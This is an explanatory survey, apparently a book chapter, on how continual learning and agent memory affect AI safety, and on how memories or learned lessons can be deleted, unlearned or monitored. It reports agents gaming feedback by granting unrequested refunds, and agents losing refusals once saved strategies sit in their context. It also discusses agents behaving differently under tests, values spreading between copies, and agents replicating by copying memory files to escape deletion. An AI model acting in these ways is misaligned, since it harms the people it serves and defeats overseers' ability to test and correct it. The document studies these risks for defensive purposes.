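Memory saved from one task can also change how an agent behaves on others. In an experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful programs. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights of the underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed the same. A longer prompt might weaken refusals whatever it contains, and this comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the strategies' content.

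An agent can also learn a bad lesson from feedback. A customer-service agent whose memory shows that refunds earned high ratings may start offering them to customers who haven't asked, at the company's expense. This is a form of reward hacking. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained past successes of this kind, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none of the models did so without the memory.

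In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. The agent had apparently learned the wrong lesson from that single interaction. This was one simulation with 10 test questions per check, so it is better evidence that a collapse can happen than of how often it does.

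Weight changes failed differently in the same study, with models that trained on data they had generated themselves gradually becoming less safe over 200 steps. A model trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Two remedies improved safety but did not restore the original behaviour. Further safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, and telling the agent to treat the notes in its memory as references rather than rules reduced successful harmful requests from 20.6% to 13.1%.

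### Testing the same questions as memory grows

Counting an agent's mistakes over months doesn't show whether memory caused them, because the work may also have changed. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested email agents on a mailbox from the period leading up to the collapse of the energy company Enron. An agent without memory accumulated violations, as did one with memory.

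They therefore asked the same 40 questions after every 200 interactions, using a copy of the agent's memory and not saving the answers. They blamed memory for a violation only if the same model answered unsafely with memory and safely without it, and the unsafe content came from the retrieved notes. One agent had read in two authorised emails that employee A would receive £15,000 in severance and employee B £25,000, and it had summarised these figures as a range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which no one had authorised.

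In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to roughly 30–50% for memory systems that retrieved widely from past interactions. It mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the order of past interactions did not change the general trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. Making a change last is therefore in tension with leaving other behaviour alone, since a system that retrieves only recent messages is safer partly because it uses fewer old lessons.

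Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions on which at least one system had already gone wrong, so their rates don't show how often deployed agents fail. A random sample gave the same upward trend at lower rates. Their measure also counts answers that memory made unsafe without subtracting those it made safer, but a separate comparison found more violations overall among agents with memory.

A second experiment tested agents that could use files and passwords on a developer's computer. Each agent's memory included its own note about a routine task, and following it would expose a password. The researchers kept the note the same while adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversation around it. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and software platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other. Harmless content can therefore weaken an agent's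 caution as it accumulates, which resembles the dilution of rules in a long context.

### Biased feedback and misleading notes

In Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), *MemEvoBench*, the memory contained a mixture of accurate and misleading notes from the start. Nine models answered three rounds of related questions, and the software saved each answer. In half of the runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. Averaging the nine models' results gives these rates of unsafe responses:

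| Task | Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about health, money and similar subjects | None | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Questions about health, money and similar subjects | Biased | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Tasks using tools | None | 75.6% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Tasks using tools | Biased | 74.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% |

Biased feedback made the third round worse by about 10 points for the questions and 6 for the tool tasks. But memory may not be the cause when the unsafe rate rises from one round to the next. Xie and colleagues reran some models without memory. On the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate over the three rounds was 27.3%, 32.3% and 21.2% without memory, compared with 67%, 55% and 55% with it. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate without memory was 78.3%, 83.1% and 89.2%, almost the same as with it. The later tool tasks therefore seem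 to have been harder to do safely, with or without memory. The evidence that memory makes models less safe is much stronger for the questions.

### What frozen weights guarantee

A system with frozen weights can still drift. The coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 points without any change to its weights. With fixed weights, the same full input always produces the same probabilities for each answer, but the user's message is only part of that input. The rest includes the recent conversation and the retrieved notes, which change as people use the system, so the same question can receive a different answer next month.

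When the weights are frozen, a note can't overwrite what the model learned in training, and the model still has its original abilities once the software removes the note. But safety tests before release cover the model only with the memory the testers gave it, often none, so they don't show how it behaves with a year of someone's notes.

Outsiders can also plant false records in a system's memory, and fixed weights don't stop the system from rereading them. Lam and colleagues point out that an error can build up and persist in a memory that keeps rewriting itself, while a single bad retrieval from a fixed database affects only the step where it happens.

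### Using context to protect the weights

Learning in context may also help weight updates last without damaging older knowledge. Chan presented tests of this idea in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference. A model that learns in context can infer more accurately which task it is doing, and training can then target the weights that matter for that task.

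The two-weight model can illustrate this with a third input that is 3 for this company's files and 0 for everything else, and whose weight starts at zero. A gradient step that fully corrects the new case then puts most of the change into the third weight, and the old answer falls from 1 to only 0.94, compared with 0.4 without the third input. This protection depends on identifying the company correctly, because the answer to an old case would change a great deal if its third input were also 3.

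Experiments with small networks support the principle. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025), networks that adjusted themselves to an inferred context kept performing well on all their earlier tasks, while networks trained on the same sequence of tasks without this adjustment quickly forgot them. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) argues that networks forget most when no information about the current task reaches the weights they use for prediction. Its experiments use handwritten digits, a very different setting from a language model that takes corrections from thousands of users.

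Chan also warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. Developers who update weights during use would have to keep testing the new versions, and they would have to do the same for a frozen model whose memory grows. Asking successive snapshots the same set of questions, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, would work in both cases.

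## Inspecting a change and undoing it

Suppose the user with the invoices opens the assistant's memory and finds the note "Dates in this company's files put the day first". The note may have little or no effect if the software seldom retrieves it. Deleting it may not change the answers if the assistant has copied the rule into other notes. A readable record is therefore enough to find a lesson, but not to measure or remove its effect.

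### The deletion test

To measure what a passage in the context does, we can remove it, have the model process everything after it again, and compare the answers. Chlon and Huang express the result in bits:

$$\Delta_G(Q)=\log_2\frac{p(Q\mid D)}{p(Q\mid R)}$$

D is the full context, G is the passage, R is D without G, and Q is the answer of interest. If the model gives "5 June" a probability of 0.9 with the day-first note and 0.1 without it, the note raises that answer's log-probability by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

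Removing any sentence can shift an answer slightly, because it changes the length and format of the context. A control run therefore removes a sentence of the same form that is irrelevant to the question, such as "Files from this company are usually in PDF format". If this lowers the probability of 5 June only from 0.9 to 0.89, a drop of about 0.02 bits in log probability, then nearly all of the note's effect comes from its content.

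Chlon and Huang's clearest demonstration used a network that predicts which points in space lie inside an object from a sample of points on its surface. When they removed the 300 points that showed a small feature of a chair, the network's average probability for that feature fell from 0.98 to 0.001, a loss of 17.66 bits per question. Removing 300 similar points from another part of the chair caused a loss of 0.001 bits. They also tested two language models on factual claims, with and without a passage of evidence. A score based on this comparison would rank a passage that supported its claim above one that didn't about 91% of the time.

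The test measures only what a passage adds to the rest of the context. If the user states the day-first rule twice, removing just one statement may change nothing, but removing both would bring back the wrong dates. A score of zero can therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the context contains a second copy.

### Why hiding a passage is not enough

Stopping the model from attending to an unwanted passage is faster than processing a long context again, but the stored keys and values computed after the passage still contain information from it.

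Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how much remains. They wrote 600 histories in which a later record replaced an earlier one. In one, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, is first listed as the creator of the character Abe Sapien. A later record replaces him with Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The model had to name the creator's employer according to the updated records and according to the earlier ones.

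With the whole history visible, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 97% of the questions about the earlier records. With the replaced records hidden, it still answered 82% correctly. When the researchers also rebuilt the later entries, accuracy fell to 45%. Rebuilding raised accuracy on questions about the current records from 84% to 96%, so the leftover traces had been causing errors. The remaining 45% need not come from a leak, since the old answer still appeared somewhere in the text in 520 of the 600 cases.

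*Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) describes a compromise that takes less compute, in which the software deletes the passage and recomputes only some of the later entries. The entries it skips keep any information they absorbed from the deleted passage.

Complete removal can also take away too much. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, one record gave a duration as 12 hours, and a later one changed the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When the researchers deleted the first record and rebuilt the cache, Qwen3-32B answered only 5% of such questions in full, usually because it no longer had the unit. When they hid only the number 12, it answered all of them in full. Likewise, a user's wrong remark about dates could contain the only mention of which supplier sent the invoice.

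### Asking an assistant to forget

Most users will simply ask the assistant to forget something. Xie and colleagues built their paired dialogues to test such requests, and their benchmark, BEMULA, contains 135 of them. Some ask the assistant to forget a single fact or a combination of facts. Others cover a whole category such as finance, everything from a certain month, or a conclusion the assistant could draw from other facts. The rest ask it to replace an old value with a new one.

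After each request to forget a fact, the researchers asked for the fact directly and then tried to extract it in five other ways, such as role-play and yes-or-no guesses. They also checked whether the system could learn a similar new fact and still remembered three unrelated ones. A system got credit for forgetting a fact only if it had revealed that fact in the control version, where nobody asked it to forget.

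None of the six memory systems fulfilled more than 1.5% of the requests on every count, which is 2 out of 135. The standard is strict. A request about one fact comes with about 11 questions, and a system that got each right 80% of the time, independently, would pass only 9% of such requests. But the separate scores were low too, as these results with GPT-5.6-Luna show:

| System | Forgot the fact when asked directly | Resisted extraction | Kept unrelated facts |
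|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, no memory system | 26.8% | 27.6% | 73.3% |
| Naive RAG | 14.7% | 12.9% | 67.3% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 80.0% |
| A-MEM | 33.0% | 24.7% | 59.3% |
| LightMem | 17.9% | 18.0% | 88.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.1% | 18.7% | 82.7% |

LangMem's 37.9% is better than it looks, because with this model LangMem could recall only about half of the facts in the first place. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it forgot 40.6% of the facts on request and kept 74% of the unrelated ones, the best balance of any memory system.

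The systems failed most often because the request never led to a deletion. Naive RAG, which stores every message and retrieves similar ones, saved the request as one more message. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. LightMem makes its changes offline, too late for the test. Mem0 can delete facts, but its update step rarely did.

Deletion can also fail because some systems store the same information as original messages, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. LangMem removes only the notes it retrieves while processing the deletion request. Its success rate with GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 66.7% in the shortest dialogues to 21.9% in the longest, where it had more notes to search.

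An assistant can also work out a deleted fact from what remains. If it knows the user's address and the date they moved in, it can calculate how long they have lived there, even after the user asks it to forget that. When the researchers tried to reconstruct a forgotten fact from related ones, no memory system blocked more than 27.2% of the attempts.

Other systems removed or withheld too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the full conversation in context could not delete anything, but it became less likely to answer. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it incorrectly answered that it did not have the information.

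Requests to replace a value, which are closest to an ordinary correction, went much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually stayed in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. This matters far more when the old value is the address of someone hiding from a former partner than when it is a date format.

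### Copies that outlive the original

BEMULA did not test deletion by hand, which gives the software a clear instruction. Even with a clear instruction, deleting a message leaves the notes that the assistant wrote from it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write notes from them in the form of summaries and facts. The model copied the exact secret into its notes in 60 cases. After the researchers deleted the original messages, an attacker with all the files could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. When the system instead encrypted each message separately and destroyed its key, the attacker still recovered 67 from the notes. The researchers also found that version 2.2.1 of the memory software mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

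Their remedy, Linera, derives each note's encryption key from the keys of everything the model saw when it wrote the note. Destroying one message's key makes every note that could depend on that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without the software having to find them. The attacker then recovered none of the secrets.

This also destroys notes that had nothing to do with the secret. If f messages lie behind a note and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the note is

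$$1-(1-p)^f$$

When users delete 1% of messages, a note based on 4 messages has a 4% chance of being lost, and one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. In the experiment, summaries of whole sessions drew on an average of 181.5 messages, some of them indirectly through earlier summaries, and deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the notes. When the model wrote its notes from four messages at a time, only 3.8% were lost. The system can also have the model rewrite lost notes from the surviving messages, which restored its answers to their original quality.

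A narrower rule links each note only to the three sources most similar to it. In a smaller test, this destroyed 56 items instead of 526. But in the larger test it revealed the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets, so a good guess about which sources mattered doesn't provide a guarantee.

A user who corrects a mistake usually wants to repair the affected notes rather than lose them. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the wrong record and everything derived from it out of use at once. The software then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid, checks the results and puts only those that pass back into use. Six existing memory systems left 70–94% of the affected items in use when the researchers deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool the agent relied on.

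With MemoRepair, none of the affected notes stayed in use, but this result follows from its design and assumes a complete record of which notes came from which sources. In tests with tool-using agents, MemoRepair restored only 45% of the potentially repairable items after corrections and 22% after deletions.

### Deleting a memory in ChatGPT

A ChatGPT user who wants to remove a fact has to trace some of its sources by hand. OpenAI says the fact may be in a saved memory, current or archived chats, the memory summary, files in the user's library, or a connected app such as Gmail. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat, so OpenAI advises users to delete both, along with any other source of the fact.

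Some of ChatGPT's memory controls do less than users might expect from the menu. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and if the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them. The invoice rule could therefore come back after the user thought it was gone.

Under some replies, ChatGPT also lists the chats, memories or files that it used. The list helps the user guess why ChatGPT read a date a certain way, but it may be incomplete and can't confirm that something was deleted. Deletion can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

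### Finding a lesson in the weights

Even finding a lesson is difficult when it is stored in a model's weights. Engineers have three main tools: comparing versions of the model, tracing behaviour to training data, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside the model.

Comparing versions is the most dependable of these. Engineers ask the model the same questions before and after an update, and any consistent difference is an effect of the update. This works well for behaviour that someone thought to test. Comparing the weights themselves is exact but hard to interpret, since different weights don't necessarily mean that two models learned different things. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), three training runs on the same examples ended with different weights because they filled the gaps left by deleted examples differently.

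Data tracing looks for the training examples behind a model's answer. Influence functions, one approach, estimate how the model would differ if a given example had been missing, without retraining it. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), such methods generally fail at the scale of modern models. Retraining without the example is more reliable but usually takes far too much computation. As Abdullah X points out, nobody can prove from the final weights that an example was never used, so an audit has to rely on records kept during training.

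Interpretability has had some success with broad changes. In 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers linked certain features to GPT-4o's misbehaviour. But Li, Dai and colleagues showed in 2026 that such findings may not carry over to another model. Neither result lets an engineer inspect a model's weights and find that it learned the wrong date rule from one user.

### Restoring an earlier version

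If a lesson in the weights turns out to be wrong, the surest fix is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the update. This removes the lesson exactly, but also everything the model learned afterwards.

Recording the change that each lesson made and subtracting only the wrong one can fail, as the model with two weights shows. It starts with weights (1, 1) and answers 1.4 for the case (0.6, 0.8). This time the answer is right, but a user wrongly corrects it to 0.4, and one gradient step moves the weights to (0.4, 0.2). Another user then correctly says that the case (0, 1) should give 0.9, and a second step moves the weights to (0.4, 0.9).

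| Repair | Weights | First case (should be 1.4) | Second case (should be 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Restore the checkpoint | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Subtract the first change | (1, 1.7) | 1.96 | 1.7 |
| Restore, then repeat only the second lesson | (1, 0.9) | 1.32 | 0.9 |

Subtracting the wrong change gives the worst answers in the table. Most of the second change compensated for damage from the first, so it overcorrects once the first is removed. Going back to the checkpoint and repeating the later lesson avoids this.

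Abdullah X tested this kind of replay on real language models. During training, the software recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. It then went back to a checkpoint and repeated the training with blanks in place of the deleted examples. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched the one from a separate reference run.

The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training, so it saved almost nothing. If the examples to delete are scattered at random, the earliest one is likely to come near the start. With m of them, the share of training that the software must repeat is about

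$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

even if a checkpoint exists just before the earliest. That is half for one example and 95% for 20. The method also works only if the developer kept the records and checkpoints in advance, and the tests each used a single graphics processor.

Separate adapters make removal much easier. If an adapter contains one lesson and the original weights are frozen, detaching it restores the original model exactly. But the system must store the adapters separately, and when it needs several lessons it must combine them, which can cause the interference found in MidBrain's tests.

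### Unlearning one item

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen information from a trained model without restoring an old version. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that the term should apply only if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without the data. They would exclude methods that merely teach a model to refuse or avoid certain answers. Many methods aim only to suppress information because, according to *SoK* (2025), truly removing it often requires changing all of a model's weights, which is difficult at scale and can damage the model's other abilities.

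A common approach runs gradient descent in reverse. It changes the weights to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{z\in F}\ell(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{|K|}\sum_{z\in K}R(z,\theta)$$

F contains the items to forget, and K contains a sample of items to keep. The first term is the model's error on F, so increasing it makes the unwanted answers less likely. R rewards the model for keeping its behaviour on K, and λ sets the weight of R.

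Unlearning can leave a secret easy to find. Suppose a model has memorised that a postcode contains the digit 7, and unlearning makes 7 the least likely of the ten digits. Anyone who can see the probabilities can then find the digit by looking for the lowest one.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used this trick to test five unlearning methods. They trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then had it unlearn some of them. After one version of reversed gradient descent, the model usually answered questions about the postcodes with nonsense, but the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step. They also recovered information after other methods. The trick needs access to the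 model's probabilities and suits data with a fixed format, so the 97% doesn't apply to unlearning in general.

Other work shows that forgotten information can return without such access. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which models revealed such information when researchers rephrased the question, translated it or added a prompt designed to get around safeguards. Further training can also bring it back, and Abdullah X cites evidence that behaviour a model seems to have forgotten can sometimes be restored quickly.

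Better algorithms may not solve all of this. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that when a model is trained in several stages, as current ones are, the result of unlearning depends on the order of those stages. A method that uses only the items to forget, and not the training history, therefore can't always produce the model that retraining without those items would have.

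A hidden trace of a wrong date rule may be harmless, because the rule doesn't need to be kept secret. But using unlearning to lower the probability of day-first answers doesn't teach the model when to put the month first, so new training with correct examples is probably more useful.

### Repairing a wrong date rule

Suppose the user with the invoices was wrong. Only one supplier writes dates with the day first, and the company's own files put the month first. The user discovers this after three weeks, when the assistant has already used the rule in a payment schedule.

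| Where the rule is | How to find it | How to remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Read the chat | Delete the message and rebuild what follows, or start a new chat | Replies that already applied the rule |
| Saved note | Read the memory | Correct the note, then rebuild the notes derived from it | The original chat, backups and logs |
| Weight edit | Check the record of edits | Restore the old weights and recalculate the later edits | Side effects, if someone only subtracts the edit |
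| Fine-tuning | Check the training records | Detach the adapter, or restore a checkpoint and repeat later training without the bad examples | Traces of the rule, if the engineer uses unlearning instead |

In the conversation, the user would more naturally write "I was wrong, only this supplier puts the day first". Both statements then remain in the context, but the model usually follows the right one. Correcting the saved note takes more care, since the assistant may have recorded in another note that a payment is due on 5 June when it is due on 6 May. Correcting the general rule won't change that date, so the software has to find the second note and work out the date again from the invoice.

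None of these repairs corrects the payment schedule, which is an ordinary file. Someone has to find and correct the wrong dates, and perhaps pay a late fee.

To make the note reliably reversible, the store needs:

- **Provenance.** Each note should record who supplied it, when, and in which conversation. The user could then see that a rule about the whole company came from one remark about one invoice.
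- **Versions.** The store should keep earlier wordings, so that someone can reverse a bad rewrite. Lam and colleagues propose keeping a permanent log of the original interactions beside the editable notes and regularly correcting the notes against it, though they haven't tested the design.
- **Links to derived notes.** A correction to one note should lead the software to every summary, rule or stored result that used it.

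Current systems often lack links showing which notes a deletion should affect. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that 153 dealt with provenance, mostly by keeping fixed logs without these links. *MoM* (2026) comes closer by tracking where the information in its memory came from and whether it still holds.

Keeping old versions also conflicts with deletion. The store can undo a mistake only if it still has the old text, but deleting a door code means erasing every copy, including those in the version history. When a user says "forget that", the software has to determine whether to undo a change or permanently erase the information.

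## The argument that learning outside the weights is safer

Correcting a note is easier than retraining a model, even if copies of the note survive elsewhere. Several writers on AI safety start from this difference and argue that AI systems should learn outside their weights where they can. The full argument has five premises:

1. People can read the changes, because the system keeps them as text.
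2. People can remove the changes.
3. While the weights stay fixed, behaviour can move only so far from that of the tested model.
4. Tests before release therefore stay informative while the system is in use.
5. This kind of learning is capable enough to replace weight updates.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) comes closest to defending all five premises, though with reservations. It is part of the sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", which generally favours learning through text. Fazl Barez defends the premises about removal and testing in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The blogger HunterJay defends the premise about capability in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026). If that premise is false, learning through text could still be safer, but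 developers would have a strong reason to update the weights anyway.

### Bounded, legible and individual changes

The sequence classifies learning agents by three properties, each a matter of degree. An agent's updates are bounded if it can't drift arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. They are legible if people can tell what the agent learned. The third property is whether a memory belongs to one copy of the agent or is shared among many. The sequence describes unbounded, illegible updates as the most dangerous, and illegible memories shared among many copies as a further risk.

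These properties don't depend only on whether a lesson is inside the weights:

| Where the lesson sits | Bounded? | Legible? | Who shares it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's saved note | Partly | Yes | One user |
| A team's CLAUDE.md file | Partly | Yes | The team's agents |
| A trained cache of keys and values | Partly | Poorly, though it may correspond to a known text | Anyone who loads it |
| An adapter for one company | Only if someone limits the training | No | The company |
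| Continual training of the central model | Only if someone limits the training | No | Everyone |

The argument assumes that people can read what the model has learned. They can't read a trained cache, even though it is outside the weights, so the argument applies only to memory in ordinary language. Even then, a note shared by thousands of agents could do far more harm than an adapter that serves one company.

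### How an agent's values could change

The sequence's main worry is that an agent's goals or values could change after release, and it describes three routes.

One risk of updating an agent's weights during use is that developers lose control over what it learns from. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, the agent learns from its job, which sometimes rewards bad behaviour too. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who negotiate for a living can become more manipulative. An agent that learns from sales figures might change in the same way. The change can also spread beyond the job, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated ones. The sequence suggests that developers who update weights during use could repeat a little character training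 before each day's release to reinforce the values they intended.

Another route is what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person might similarly move from common-sense morality to utilitarianism, the view that only overall welfare matters. An agent that must be both helpful and honest will meet cases where the two conflict, and it might settle them by ranking one above the other. If it has memory, it can save that conclusion and apply it to everything afterwards. The sequence acknowledges that several researchers doubt agents will reflect on their highest goals at all.

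In the last route, values spread between agents through shared memories or shared weight updates. Alex Mallen, whose argument the sequence adopts, points out that an agent with a long-term desire for influence has a motive to pass that desire to later copies. Most other values give an agent no such motive, so the values that spread best may be among the most dangerous.

Text memory is enough for all three routes, but it has the advantage that someone might notice the change. A monitor could find the sentence "When helpfulness and honesty conflict, choose helpfulness" in a memory file, whereas a similar change in the weights might show only in behaviour.

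### Reading the changes

When an agent keeps its memory in ordinary language, another model can check that memory as well as the agent's actions and reasoning. A filter can also examine what the agent kept from a document, which is usually much less text than the document itself. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) recommends human-readable memory as one of several layers of defence.

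The most serious objection is that notes may not stay readable. HunterJay proposes training models to write better memories by rewarding notes that help later copies of the model and penalising long ones, but acknowledges that this could produce dense notes that people struggle to understand. For example, an assistant might shorten the day-first rule to "inv: d1", which later copies would interpret correctly but an auditor wouldn't understand. Developers could respond by rewarding notes that an untrained reader understands, though these notes would be somewhat longer.

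The volume of memory is also a problem. In HunterJay's own example, an agent adds up to 10,000 tokens of memory a day, or roughly 6,000 words. A company with 100 such agents would accumulate up to about 600,000 words a day, so other models would have to do most of the reading. They could search for known warning signs, but a misleading note may not contain any. Notes also have to be faithful, meaning they reflect what the agent actually learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a prediction that memory faithfulness will become a separate research field.

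None of this makes weights easier to read, so text still has an advantage for now. That advantage could shrink if interpretability improves, since weight updates could in principle be readable too.

### Removing the changes

Barez compares deleting a harmful document to fixing a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. The comparison makes deletion sound easier than it is, since the assistants in the BEMULA tests hardly ever forgot a fact completely when users asked them to. But if a system's weights are fixed, the operator can always return to the tested model by erasing the entire memory, though this also erases every useful lesson the system has learned.

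That remedy assumes the operator controls all the copies, and text is easy to copy. A memory of 500,000 tokens takes up about 2 megabytes, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. In a scenario by the blogger Egg Syntax, which the sequence discusses, agents replicate by copying the files that define their personality and starting new agents with those files in context. The files could work with any sufficiently capable model, so the agents don't need to steal any weights, and an operator who deleted the original would stop only that copy.

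According to the sequence, text is more dangerous than weights in this respect, but opaque spread through shared memories is still the greater worry. Investigators can at least search for copied text, although an agent could reword it.

The comparison with surgery leaves out an advantage of central weight updates. A company that serves one model to everyone from its own computers can replace a bad version with the previous one for all users at once. To correct a bad lesson stored in a million separate memories, it would have to find the lesson in each of them.

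### How far a frozen model can move

The premise that fixed weights limit drift is the hardest of the five to defend as it stands, because the notes that shape an assistant's answers keep changing. Ordinary use can still lead the system to behave badly. One coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points once its own saved strategies were in its context. The number of possible notes of a given length is finite, but that limit is too loose to offer protection. If a model knows 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible notes of 1,000 tokens.

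Fixed weights probably limit a model's ability to gain new abilities more than they limit changes in its behaviour. Samuel Knoche suggests in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) that learning in context mostly recombines concepts the model already has. A small model may therefore fail to learn advanced chemistry from a note. But nearly every model can already refuse or comply with a request, so a note only has to influence which it does.

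According to Barez, a model that learns continually through weight updates could gradually overwrite its safety training, because no barrier separates the weights behind safe behaviour from those behind other abilities. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan gives the example of someone who trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on a small collection of web text and turned it back into something like a raw text predictor.

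A developer could also set a limit on how far a model may change, rather than assume that one exists. Barez proposes requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of their tested state, with automatic re-evaluation if they drift too far. For example, the developer might suspend learning if the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests drops by more than 2 percentage points. Such a limit isn't a reason to prefer learning in context over learning in weights, or the reverse.

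### Whether tests before release stay informative

Barez uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to argue for testing frozen models. While CodeBot's weights are fixed, people use the same model that evaluators tested, so the results hold until the next version. If CodeBot updates its weights as it works, the results gradually stop applying. It might learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who ask legitimate questions. It might learn that users who push back on a refusal are usually honest, and so refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise formal tests and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

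Barez explicitly excludes chat memory and retrieval from this problem because they don't change the weights. But notes could produce all three changes. CodeBot might save a guide to an exploit, a remark that users who object are usually professionals, or a description of what a test looks like. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, take a wider view. They count learning within a session, through stored records and through changed parameters as three levels of continual learning, and argue that testing a single snapshot is inadequate for all three.

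Testers could give the model an artificial memory before release, but realistic ones are hard to make. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* reports Mallen's point that real memories contain long causal chains. Suppose an agent offers a client a discount in January. The client mentions it to a supplier, the supplier asks for similar terms in March, and the agent saves a rule about discounts in April. Testers can easily invent 500,000 tokens of notes, but it is harder to make those notes depend on one another and on other people's reactions over several months. The sequence still expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be good enough if learning is text-based and sufficiently bounded. The rising violations in the Enron and office simulations are a reason for less optimism.

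Central weight updates are safer than personal memory in one respect, because the developer tests and numbers each new version before releasing it. A developer that releases an update every month has 12 versions a year to test. If a million users' memories each change once a day, there are 365 million states a year, and nobody reviews them. The counterargument is that a bad personal memory usually harms one user, while a mistake that gets through the tests of a central update affects everyone. A monthly update also can't replace memory when a single customer needs the model to apply a lesson the same afternoon.

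Chan points out that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that a model that keeps learning may adapt to tests it sees repeatedly. Testing a copy of the model and discarding its answers avoids this adaptation. To reduce the cost, Chan suggests classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity during use. These can perform about as well as a language model judge and cost much less.

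Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The invoice assistant should read 03/04/2026 the same way whether the total is £100 or £10,000. The test works before and after the user's correction because the tester doesn't need to know which reading is right. But it would miss an error that the assistant makes consistently, and researchers haven't yet tried it on continually learning systems.

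### Testing trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops rather than its state at a single time. They describe its behaviour at any moment by a profile of capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). As the system learns, this profile follows a trajectory, and different users push the profile in different directions.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system in sandboxes (controlled environments) and take each copy through a long series of sessions. Some sessions would follow a script, some would have simulated users who react to the system's answers, and some would let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure the profile. These measurements would show how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how easily an attacker could cause it.

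The evaluators would then use these records to train a monitor that predicts a system's later profile from its current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor could warn the developer that a particular user's assistant was likely to become unsafe, so no one would have to test every memory after every change.

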